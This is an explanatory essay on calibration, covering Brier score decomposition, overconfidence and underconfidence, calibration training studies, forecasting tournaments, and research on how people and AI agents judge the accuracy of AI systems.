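# How evaluation and feedback bring judgements of capability into line with actual capability

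## What does it mean to judge a capability accurately?

A capability judgement is a stated belief about what a person or an AI system can do. It can be a rating ("I play at about 1,700"), a yes or no, or a probability, such as an 80% chance that a system completes a given task. People act on these beliefs when they take on a job, hand one to a colleague or decide whether to check a program's output. Much of the mathematics for scoring them comes from meteorologists, who developed it between 1950 and the 1970s to assess their probability forecasts. Psychologists use the same ideas to study how well people judge their own knowledge, and researchers now apply them to AI systems and the people who rely on those systems.

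Small errors in beliefs about a system's capability can change what people do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system that succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who believes the rate is 70% may delegate too much, while one who believes it is 60% does more by hand and misses some of the gain from delegating.

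### Three kinds of judge

Chess is an unusually clean test of how people judge their own skill, because every tournament player has an Elo rating, a public number calculated from their results against other rated players. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports on 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their actual ratings. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 63%, so the average respondent was in effect claiming to be a clear favourite against someone with the same actual rating.

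*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the accuracy of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to questions. Participants read a model's answers with its explanations and stated the probability that each answer was right. In the basic version of the experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all of them old models by now. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this second ability is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is given a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was only about 0.59 or 0.60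 for the participants' judgements, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

The judge can also be the AI system itself. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each proposed fix and estimated the probability that it worked. The average estimate was 73% against an actual success rate of 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were far too high, and they also carried very little information about which fixes worked, with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

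All three judges err upwards, but "overconfident" is too coarse a word for what went wrong in each case.

### A wrong average and too much certainty

Calibration is the match between a person's stated confidence and the share of their claims that turn out to be true. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) gives the standard test, which is that 80% of the claims to which someone assigns a probability of 80% should be true. Overconfidence is confidence higher than the results justify, and underconfidence is the reverse. Underconfidence is also a fault, because an estimate with more doubt than the evidence warrants gives a decision-maker less information than it could.

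Within overconfidence, Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate errors that researchers had often run together. A student who thinks she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, and got three, has overestimated her score. Her average belief is wrong. Overprecision is a matter of certainty. Suppose each of 100 students is at least 90% sure of having scored below five, and 20 of them in fact scored above five. These students are too certain, and what they are too certain of is that they did *badly*. So excessive certainty doesn't require a high opinion of oneself. (Moore and Healy's third variety, ranking oneself too high against other people, concerns comparison with others and plays little part in what follows.)

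Overestimating one's performance and overrating the precision of one's knowledge are hard to distinguish when an experimenter asks about one question at a time, because someone who is too sure of having got an item right has made both errors. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of the studies of overestimation used this design. Asking people to estimate their total score and say how sure they are of it reduces the problem.

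Another way is to look at probabilities across the whole range from 0 to 100%. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each cell was cancerous. They knew that half the cells would be, and across the whole range their probabilities ran only slightly low. Yet almost half of their answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%, from people who sorted the cells correctly only about 70% of the time. The analysis uses a simple curve:

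log-odds of the actual frequency = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A judge with α = 1 and β = 0 is perfectly calibrated. A β below zero means the judge's probabilities are too high across the whole range, and an α below 1 means they are too close to 0% and 100%. The novices began with an α of about 0.28. Ignoring their small β, this means that cells a novice called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 65% of the time.

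A wrong average doesn't necessarily show bias. Moore and Healy point out that people rarely know exactly how they did, so a sensible estimate lies between what they expected beforehand and their impression afterwards. Someone who expects to score five but scores three on a hard quiz will reasonably guess about four. If the same person scores eight on an easy quiz, they will guess about seven. So even unbiased people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. The coding agents faced hard tasks, and a test on hard tasks alone can't establish that a judge would overestimate on all tasks. Still, this effect probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 77% and 22%.

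### The Brier score and what it contains

A single number can grade a whole set of probabilities. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula that Brier proposed in 1950, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (y − p)²

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gives 100% to everything that happens and 0% to everything that doesn't scores zero, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Scores from different publications are comparable only if they use the same scale. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018), for example, adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which exactly doubles the score.

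A poor Brier score doesn't reveal its own cause. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

To compute them, sort the judgements into groups by stated probability. For each group, let P be that probability, f the share of cases that came true, and w the group's share of all the judgements. Let b be the base rate, the share of cases that came true overall. Then:

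- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- resolution = sum over groups of w(f − b)²
- reliability = sum over groups of w(f − P)²

Uncertainty depends only on the tasks, so the judge can't change it. It is largest when successes and failures are equally common. Resolution measures how well the judgements separate successes from failures, so higher is better. Reliability, despite its name, measures calibration error, so zero is ideal. Merkle and Hartman think "miscalibration" would be a more helpful label.

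Suppose someone estimates the chance that an AI model will complete each of 100 tasks. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and the model completes 35. She gives the other 50 a 30% chance, and it completes 10. The base rate is 45%.

Uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The first group succeeded 70% of the time against a stated 90%, and the second 20% against a stated 30%, so reliability is ½(0.20)² + ½(0.10)² = 0.025. One success rate is 25 points above the base rate and the other is 25 points below, so resolution is ½(0.25)² + ½(0.25)² = 0.0625. The Brier score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0.025 = 0.21, and calculating it directly over all 100 tasks gives the same result.

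Siegert's derivation shows why the parts add up. Replacing each stated probability with the observed success rate, so that 90% becomes 70% and 30% becomes 20%, lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.185. The difference, 0.025, is the reliability term. A judge who says 45% every time scores 0.2475, which is 0.0625 worse than the corrected forecasts, and this second difference is the resolution.

| Probabilities given to the two groups | Reliability (calibration error) | Resolution | Brier score |
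|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30%, as stated | 0.025 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |
| 75% and 15%, everything lowered by 15 points | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 70% and 20%, fully corrected | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 |
| 45% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |

The second row shows how the score relates to the earlier distinction. The forecaster's average probability was 60% and the success rate was 45%, so lowering every estimate by the 15-point difference removes nine-tenths of her calibration error. The lowered estimates are still slightly too certain, at 75% where 70% was right and 15% where 20% was right.

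Resolution is the same in the first three rows, even though the probabilities change. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that a statistician can always correct reliability afterwards from the record, but can't improve resolution this way. To improve resolution, the judge has to notice something about the tasks that she didn't notice before.

### Calibrated and uninformative

The judge in the last row of the table, who says 45% every time, is perfectly calibrated because the predicted outcomes do happen 45% of the time. But the judge is useless for deciding *which* tasks to give the model, since every task gets the same answer. The forecaster with the visible bias scores better, 0.21 against 0.2475. Calibration alone is a weak test of whether somebody knows what a system can do, because anyone who has looked up the average can pass it.

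An AI model can know its average error rate without knowing which of its answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws this distinction and finds that published AUC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example of what this means in practice, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers must also withhold more than half of its correct ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that choose whether to answer a question or pass it on. Such a model may attempt exactly as many questions as it can solve and still attempt the wrong ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite pattern. Every model tested was overconfident, but most predicted their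 successes better than chance.

Siegert notes that a long-run average, or base rate, is a poor standard of comparison when the thing being forecast has a trend. He tried this with forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a different score designed for quantities. The forecasts' resolution was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run average, but 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. AI capability also has a trend, so a judge who beats a model family's all-time success rate may have noticed only that newer models do better than older ones.

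### More capable, more cautious, or better informed

The gap between confidence and results can close for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Suppose the developers improve the model in the earlier example of 100 tasks, so that it now completes 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the second 50. The forecaster repeats her old figures of 90% and 30%, which are now perfectly calibrated because the model improved, although she has learned nothing.

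People can also become more capable without becoming better at judging their own capability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant did about 3 points better on a reasoning test but overestimated their results by about 4 points.

An overconfident agent can become better calibrated just by lowering its estimates, without getting better at telling its successes from its failures. Kaddour and colleagues told their reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a probability. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, across bands of confidence, fell from 0.42 to 0.30. But its estimates fell almost as much on the fixes that worked (11 points) as on those that failed (12 points), and the AUC, which measures how well the estimates separate the two, went from 0.58 to 0.55. A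 standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the gap to 0.01 without any bug-hunting. Estimates from Gemini and Claude fell more on failed fixes (18 and 16 points) than on successful ones (5 and 8 points). This is what better resolution would look like, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance for either model.

### How many judgements it takes

Small samples are a problem throughout this subject, because ten results barely distinguish an overconfident person from a well-calibrated one. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time when they are 80% confident, a bias large enough to matter in practice. Over ten such claims, they will get eight or more right about 38% of the time and appear well calibrated. A well-calibrated person will get seven or fewer right about 32% of the time and appear overconfident.

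The standard error of a success rate, which measures how far the rate typically strays by luck, is √(f(1 − f)/n) for n judgements. With f = 0.7, this is 0.458/√n. The 10-point gap equals two standard errors, the customary threshold for taking a difference seriously, when √n is about 9.17 and n is about 84. Even then, the observed gap will miss the threshold in roughly half of all samples, because 10 points is only the average gap. If the claims are right 75% of the time, the gap is 5 points and the required n rises to 300.

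These figures apply to claims at a single level of confidence, and people use many levels. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* puts the number of trials needed to estimate one person's miscalibration at "often 100 or more". In the worked example, the 20-point gap in the 90% group is about three standard errors, so it is fairly unlikely to be luck. The 10-point gap in the 30% group is less than two standard errors, so luck could reasonably explain it.

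Small samples also distort Murphy's terms. A perfectly calibrated judge who makes ten claims at 80% will have a reliability term of 0.016 on average, from luck alone. If a judge never uses the same probability twice, each judgement forms its own group with a success rate of 0 or 100%, so resolution comes out as perfect whatever the judge knows. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows a milder form of this problem, in which decomposing a finite record makes the score that recalibration could reach look better than it is. Analysts usually sort probabilities into a few broad bands for this reason, though this loses some exactness.

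The same AI model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* therefore uses five attempts per question in its main experiments to establish what a model can do.

For AI systems, results in these quantities come largely from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which evaluators score the systems, and benchmarks can contain errors. A headline benchmark score is a base rate and has the same limits. A time horizon gives somewhat more detail. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and its user has some reason to expect a higher success rate on shorter ones.

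The evaluation regime determines whether such results reach the person whose beliefs they could correct. This regime is the standing arrangement that sets what is measured, how often, by whom, and who sees the result. Tournament chess has a strict regime, with public ratings. According to Kelly and Mandel, intelligence analysts get little or no timely feedback on how their judgements turned out.

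A judge can receive two kinds of feedback, and the arithmetic above shows why they differ. Outcome feedback is the right answer or a report of what happened. Someone who says they are 80% sure and then learns they were wrong has learned almost nothing about their calibration, since a perfectly calibrated judge is wrong on one such claim in five. Performance feedback compares a person's stated confidence with their actual success rate over many judgements, such as 80% claimed against 59 right out of 84, or about 70%.

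## Which kinds of feedback make people better calibrated?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980), an early attempt to teach calibration and among the most intensive, had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and state how likely each answer was to be right. According to Stone and Opel's *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (2000), the feedback after each session consisted of a graph of the trainee's calibration, their Brier score, a measure of their overconfidence, and five to ten minutes of conversation about the results. The trainees improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

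Trainees can learn only a limited amount this quickly. Someone who sees that only 70% of the claims they were 90% sure of were true can improve at once by saying 70% whenever they feel 90% sure. If the trainees did this, their calibration should have improved without any change in resolution. Stone and Opel report that the training had no effect on resolution, which they call discrimination.

An adjustment like this should also carry over only to tasks where the trainee is overconfident by a similar amount. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total, so they are weak evidence about which tasks benefit.

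*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared several kinds of feedback. Participants forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions, and received feedback before every session except the first. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback worked, and the improvement again came in a single step, but only between the second and third sessions, after two rounds of feedback. The delay may be due to the smaller amount of evidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had given 200 answers by the time they saw their first graph, while these forecasters had made 55 forecasts by the first round of feedback and 110 by the second.

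Benson and Önkal also gave some forecasters feedback on their resolution, and according to Stone and Opel this group didn't improve on any measure. That makes sense, because you can learn that you are bad at telling winners from losers without learning what to look for in a football team.

### Knowing the subject and knowing your own record

Stone and Opel used art history to test whether calibration and discrimination are separate skills. Some participants received performance feedback, and others received environmental feedback, which is information about the subject itself. For a doctor, this could be the fact that a high fever is associated with pneumonia. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Environmental feedback improved discrimination but increased overconfidence, apparently because learning some art history raised participants' confidence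 more than their accuracy.

In an experiment published in 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained some participants by showing them samples of European and American handwriting, then tested whether participants could tell the two apart. The trained participants got 71% right, compared with 51% for untrained ones, and were better calibrated. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff didn't conclude that anyone had become a better judge of their own accuracy. People tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50 to 70% of the time and best calibrated at around 70 to 80%, so the training could have improved calibration just by making the task easier, which brought participants' ability closer to their confidence.

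By contrast, Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found in one experiment that performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel suspect that the improvement in discrimination was a measurement artifact. Participants left more than a third of the questions unanswered, so the analysis had few judgements per person. The feedback may also have prompted them to spread their answers over more levels of confidence, which inflates measured discrimination in small samples.

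### Experts who are well calibrated already

Some professionals are well calibrated without taking any course. A 1981 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (abstract reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities*, 2023) concluded that weather forecasters, who typically have several years' experience of stating probabilities, are "quite well calibrated". Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, and point out that all three groups get timely feedback.

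Weather forecasters get almost constant training in calibration from their work. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports experiments in four offices of the US National Weather Service. In the first, forecasters gave a temperature range and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. A forecaster who does this learns the actual temperature soon afterwards, can't influence it, and faces much the same question the next day. By contrast, physicians whose patients recover have little reason to go back and question their forecasts, as *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) observes.

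None of this proves that feedback is what makes weather forecasters well calibrated. Tournament chess players get regular results too, and are still overconfident. Mandel and Barnes's own data are a further difficulty, because intelligence organisations seldom keep score, and yet the analysts they studied did very well. They collected 1,514 forecasts from the reports that one intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability, and had experts establish what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which splits into Murphy's terms like this:

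0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (resolution) + 0.016 (reliability) = 0.074

Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, but including them with partial scores only raised the Brier score to 0.090.

The calibration error came mainly from underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. The effect of difficulty is surprising, since hard questions usually make people overconfident. Mandel and Barnes explain both patterns by a professional norm of caution, which would be strongest when a question is difficult or the stakes are high.

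They then corrected the forecasts with a formula, where f is the analyst's probability and t is the corrected one:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The correction multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a number, a, and any a above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%. The best value was 2.2, which turns a forecast of 75% into about 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. A cruder version, which moved each forecast to another point on the unit's existing scale (75% became 90%, and 90% became certainty), reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Mandel and Barnes chose the value of a using the same forecasts on which they tested it, which makes the result look a little better than it would on new forecasts, but the effect should be small because they fitted only one number to 1,514 forecasts.

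So a manager with a record of past forecasts could have fixed most of these analysts' miscalibration without training anybody. Training them to guard against overconfidence would have made the miscalibration worse. Suppose events that an analyst gives a 75% chance happen 92% of the time. If a course persuades her to say 65% instead, her squared calibration error on those forecasts rises from about 0.03 to 0.07.

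### A course that lowers confidence

Calibration courses are now sold commercially, and there is some evidence that even quite short ones help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice describe a contest in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took under half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration. The researchers call the study exploratory, and their comparison relies on matching similar students.

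Kelly and Mandel tested a longer course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours and includes most of what the literature recommends. It has six video modules with instruction on overconfidence, and six practice tests with a total of 200 questions, as many as in one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions. Trainees get both the right answers and performance feedback.

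Trainees also learn two techniques. In the "equivalent bet", the trainee imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if her answer is right and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she would rather spin the wheel, she should lower her stated confidence, and if she would rather bet on her answer, she should raise it. In the "premortem", she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of possible reasons why, and revises her estimate.

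The analysts answered 40 questions on the populations of large cities about a week before the course, and usually within a day or two after it. Twenty were true-or-false statements, such as "New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020", and the analysts gave their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. For the other 20, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

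Before the course, the analysts were overconfident when giving ranges and underconfident on true-or-false questions. Their ranges were much too narrow. They got 80% of the true-or-false questions right but were less than 80% confident on average. After the course, their ranges were better calibrated, but they were even more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. Their accuracy on those questions fell to 76%, a drop that could be chance. Since underconfidence grew even though accuracy fell, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

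With both tasks combined, the average bias fell from 21 points of overconfidence to 1 point, but this is an average of two errors in opposite directions. Ignoring direction, the average error on a task fell from 33 points to 19. The published averages also imply that the analysts were still overconfident by at least about 14 points on the ranges.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught people to be less confident, and I think the opposite starting points strongly support that conclusion.

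Someone who had become better at monitoring their certainty would lower it where it was too high and raise it where it was too low. The analysts lowered theirs on both kinds of question, even though they had been underconfident on the true-or-false ones. The course would have looked very effective if the researchers had used only the ranges, and harmful if they had used only the true-or-false questions.

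A second, weaker piece of evidence is that analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06), whereas a general gain in self-monitoring should show up in both. But with only 20 questions, luck alone typically moves the score of someone who gets 80% right by about 9 percentage points, and that much noise could hide a moderate correlation.

A shift towards caution is unsurprising given what the course teaches. Trainees hear several times that they are probably overconfident. The tables for interpreting their results have two grades of overconfidence, slight and extreme, but only a slight grade of underconfidence. In the premortem, trainees look for reasons to doubt an answer, never for reasons to trust it. They also learn to start with extremely wide ranges, and widening a range is an easy way to get more hits, since a range from zero to a billion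 would contain any city's population.

The study had no control group, so taking a similar test twice may account for part of the change. It also doesn't show that a more balanced course would fail in the same way. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of the questions in both training and testing. People who trained on hard questions and learned only to be less confident should then be underconfident on easy ones.

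### Two minutes of warning

Most national security officials are much too confident, at least when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, all attending courses at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

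The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% to everything. Friedman stresses that they weren't ignorant, because the statements they rated as more probable were more often true. But their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every statement.

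Unlike these officials, Mandel and Barnes's analysts were underconfident, but the two groups did very different tasks. The officials in Friedman's survey gave quick, intuitive answers on a wide range of topics, whereas the analysts wrote considered reports in their own field. Kelly and Mandel's analysts were both overconfident and underconfident in a single sitting. It is therefore risky to treat overconfidence as a fixed trait of a profession, or even of a person.

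Each official was available for only one survey, which ruled out ordinary calibration training, so Friedman randomly chose some of them to read a short text before they started. The text said that earlier participants had been systematically overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain, and it included a graph of their calibration. Reading it took two minutes on average. The 689 officials who saw it had a better average Brier score (0.274) than the 643 who didn't (0.291), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

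This feedback also worked mainly by making people less certain. The officials read about which way people like them tend to err, but learned nothing about their own record. Those who read the text gave probabilities that were on average 23 points away from 50%, compared with 28 points in the control group. Friedman estimates that this reduction in certainty accounts for 91% of the improvement. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 65% to 148%, but there is little sign that anything else contributed.

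Caution was the right lesson for this group, and it took only two minutes to teach. Still, even the officials who had read the warning did worse on average than if they had answered 50% to every question. Nobody tested them again later, so the warning may have made them more cautious only temporarily. Friedman cites Kelly and Mandel's course as further evidence that training improves judgement, but their results are a reason for care here, because the same warning could make forecasts worse in an office where they are already too cautious.

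The warning also fixes only part of the problem. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, for example that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, or the reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. People leaned towards believing whichever version they read. Moving every answer closer to 50% shrinks this bias but doesn't remove its cause. To counter it, Friedman advises considering several possibilities at once.

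### Learning caution from an AI system

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tests whether people become better calibrated just by seeing a program's probabilities. In the experiment, 300 novices first judged 100 images of white blood cells and saw the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100, and after each one saw the prediction of an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new cells with no feedback and no AI.

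The researchers displayed the same classifier's output in three ways. One group of 100 saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy because it was trained on human probability judgements. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the classifier's real accuracy and were therefore mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only the predicted category.

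Only the group that saw the cautious, badly calibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Their reliability term fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while the other two groups barely changed. On the log-odds curve, their α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Cells they called 90% likely to be cancerous were cancerous about 77% of the time, up from about 65%, so the group was still overconfident, but much less than before.

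Their resolution also rose slightly, by 0.010, but the difference from the other groups could have been due to chance. Accuracy improved by about three percentage points in all three groups. The novices may have learned only to be less confident overall, so the researchers looked for signs that they had also learned *which* cells to be less sure about.

The researchers statistically recalibrated everyone's judgements from before and after exposure to the AI. If a person has merely moved every answer towards 50%, recalibration undoes the change and the two sets of judgements match. If the person has learned to be surer about easy cells and less sure about hard ones, the later judgements will be more spread out even after recalibration. The later judgements were very slightly more spread out in every group, including the one that had seen no probabilities. This comparison was exploratory and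 relied on inspecting graphs, but it agrees with the results for resolution and accuracy. The novices had adopted the AI system's general level of certainty, but there was no sign that they had learned which cells it rated as less certain.

This explains why the better-calibrated display improved the novices' calibration less. They were already too certain, and a program that was nearly always certain, with good reason, gave them no cause to change. The result might well be reversed with underconfident learners. The paper cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence also drifted towards an AI system's. This worsened calibration for the majority, who were overconfident to begin with. The blood-cell experiment took about an hour and tested people in the same session, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

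### The dispute over outcome feedback

The blood-cell paper states without qualification that outcome feedback doesn't improve calibration, citing Baranski and Petrusic (1994) and Martin and Mandel (2025). Its own data fit the claim, since the participants who saw only predicted categories received 100 correct answers and then 100 more that were 94% reliable, and their calibration error didn't fall. But the study doesn't test the claim directly, because every group received the correct answers and there was no group without them for comparison.

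Kelly and Mandel report more mixed evidence. They cite four studies, published between 1989 and 2022, as evidence that outcome feedback can improve calibration, but also one by Foster and colleagues (2017) in which students were still overconfident after thirteen class exams. In a study by Arkes and colleagues (1987), outcome feedback made overconfident people underconfident. Outcome feedback may also increase overconfidence through hindsight bias, the tendency to feel, once you know an answer, that you knew it all along. Performance feedback has a better record, but Kelly and Mandel also list exceptions, including a 2023 study of predictions about cancer trials.

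Part of the disagreement may come from how outcome feedback is defined. Stone and Opel define it as information about whether a particular judgement was correct. Kelly and Mandel's definition includes the correct answers and a total score. Someone who was about 80% sure of each of 50 answers, and learns from the total score that she got 32 right, can work out that she should have been 64% sure, which is most of what she would have learned from performance feedback. This could be why Du and colleagues (2012), another of the studies on Kelly and Mandel's list, found that adding performance feedback to outcome feedback brought no further improvement.

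The evidence suggests that outcome feedback does little for calibration when people see correct answers one at a time, with no tally. Benson and Önkal found this, and it is what one would expect, given how little a small sample shows about calibration. It is less clear whether outcome feedback works when people can add up the results themselves, and that probably depends on whether they do.

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis of feedback experiments found that feedback improved performance on average, but that many feedback interventions lowered it. The meta-analysis measured how well people performed, not how well they judged their own performance, so it can't establish which kinds of feedback improve calibration. Feedback could make someone worse at a task but better calibrated about it, or the reverse.

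Scoring rules take a different approach, which is to reward good probabilities. A "proper" scoring rule is one under which people do best, by their own lights, if they state what they really believe. The Brier score is an example. If someone believes that an event has probability q and states p, the score she expects is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can control only the last term, which reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. So the rule gives her no reason to exaggerate or hedge, but it doesn't show her whether q is right. Someone who feels 90% sure, but is right only 65% of the time when she feels that way, will still say 90%.

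This may be why the blood-cell paper lists proper scoring rules alongside outcome feedback as methods that don't improve calibration, again citing the 1994 and 2025 studies. Its own participants were rewarded under such a rule. In the final test, their chance of winning a $4 bonus was one minus their Brier score, and the experimenters had explained that certainty would help when they were right and hurt sharply when they were wrong. After every 50 cells of practice, they also saw what chance of a bonus their answers would have earned. That number combines calibration with resolution, so people can't tell from it whether they are too sure or not sure enough.

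The incentive was also tiny. Before seeing the AI, the typical novice had a Brier score of roughly 0.255, about what they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Eliminating all of their calibration error would have raised their chance of a bonus by about six percentage points, worth about 25 cents.

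## What did forecasting tournaments show about training and scorekeeping?

Forecasting tournaments score people for months or years on events that haven't happened yet, whereas most calibration experiments last a few hours and use questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe these contests as a fair way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament between five university-based research groups. Each group recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question.

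As Moore, Swift and colleagues explain in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017), IARPA chose questions that mattered to US policy, had unambiguous criteria for resolution and would generally resolve within a year. One asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. New questions came out in batches of four or five about once a week and stayed open for 114 days on average. Forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked.

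A forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and once the outcome was known, the tournament gave each day's probability its own Brier score. It used the doubled version, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.5 to a forecaster who always says 50%. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, and someone says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest. If the event happens, her daily score is 0.32 for the first half and 0.02 for the second, an average of 0.17. If she had never revised her forecast, she would have scored 0.32. A good score therefore depends on keeping up with the news as well as judging one's own certainty.

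The Good Judgment Project, run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. But the project used algorithms to combine individual forecasts into its official ones. The algorithms gave more weight to some forecasters and to newer forecasts, and pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The project's success is therefore weak evidence about how well calibrated any individual was. Its experiments on its own volunteers provide better evidence.

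### Training, teams and superforecasters

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report on the first two years. In the first, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to one of two kinds of training or to none. It also assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. (A further 653 people traded in a prediction market.)

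The training took about 45 minutes. One version, scenario training, taught people to imagine more possible futures and to avoid incoherent probabilities, such as chances for competing outcomes that add up to more than 100%. The other, probability training, taught them to start with how often the outcome had occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past events. It also advised them to average estimates where they could and warned them about overconfidence and other common errors.

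The project later merged the two versions of the training, added some political science and summed up the advice in the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, in which C stands for comparison classes. It still designed the training to take no more than an hour.

Training improved accuracy in all four years. Among people who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions, those with probability training had Brier scores 10% better than untrained forecasters in the first year, and those with scenario training did about as well. The advantage of training was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. Trained people attempted fewer questions in the first year, so the 30-question cut-off may have removed different sorts of people from the two groups. But Mellers and colleagues kept nearly everyone in their analysis and also found a benefit in both years they studied.

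Working in a team improved accuracy more than training did. In the second year, for forecasts made midway through a question's life, untrained people working alone had an average error score of 0.39, compared with 0.36 for trained people working alone. Team members averaged 0.32 without training and 0.28 with it.

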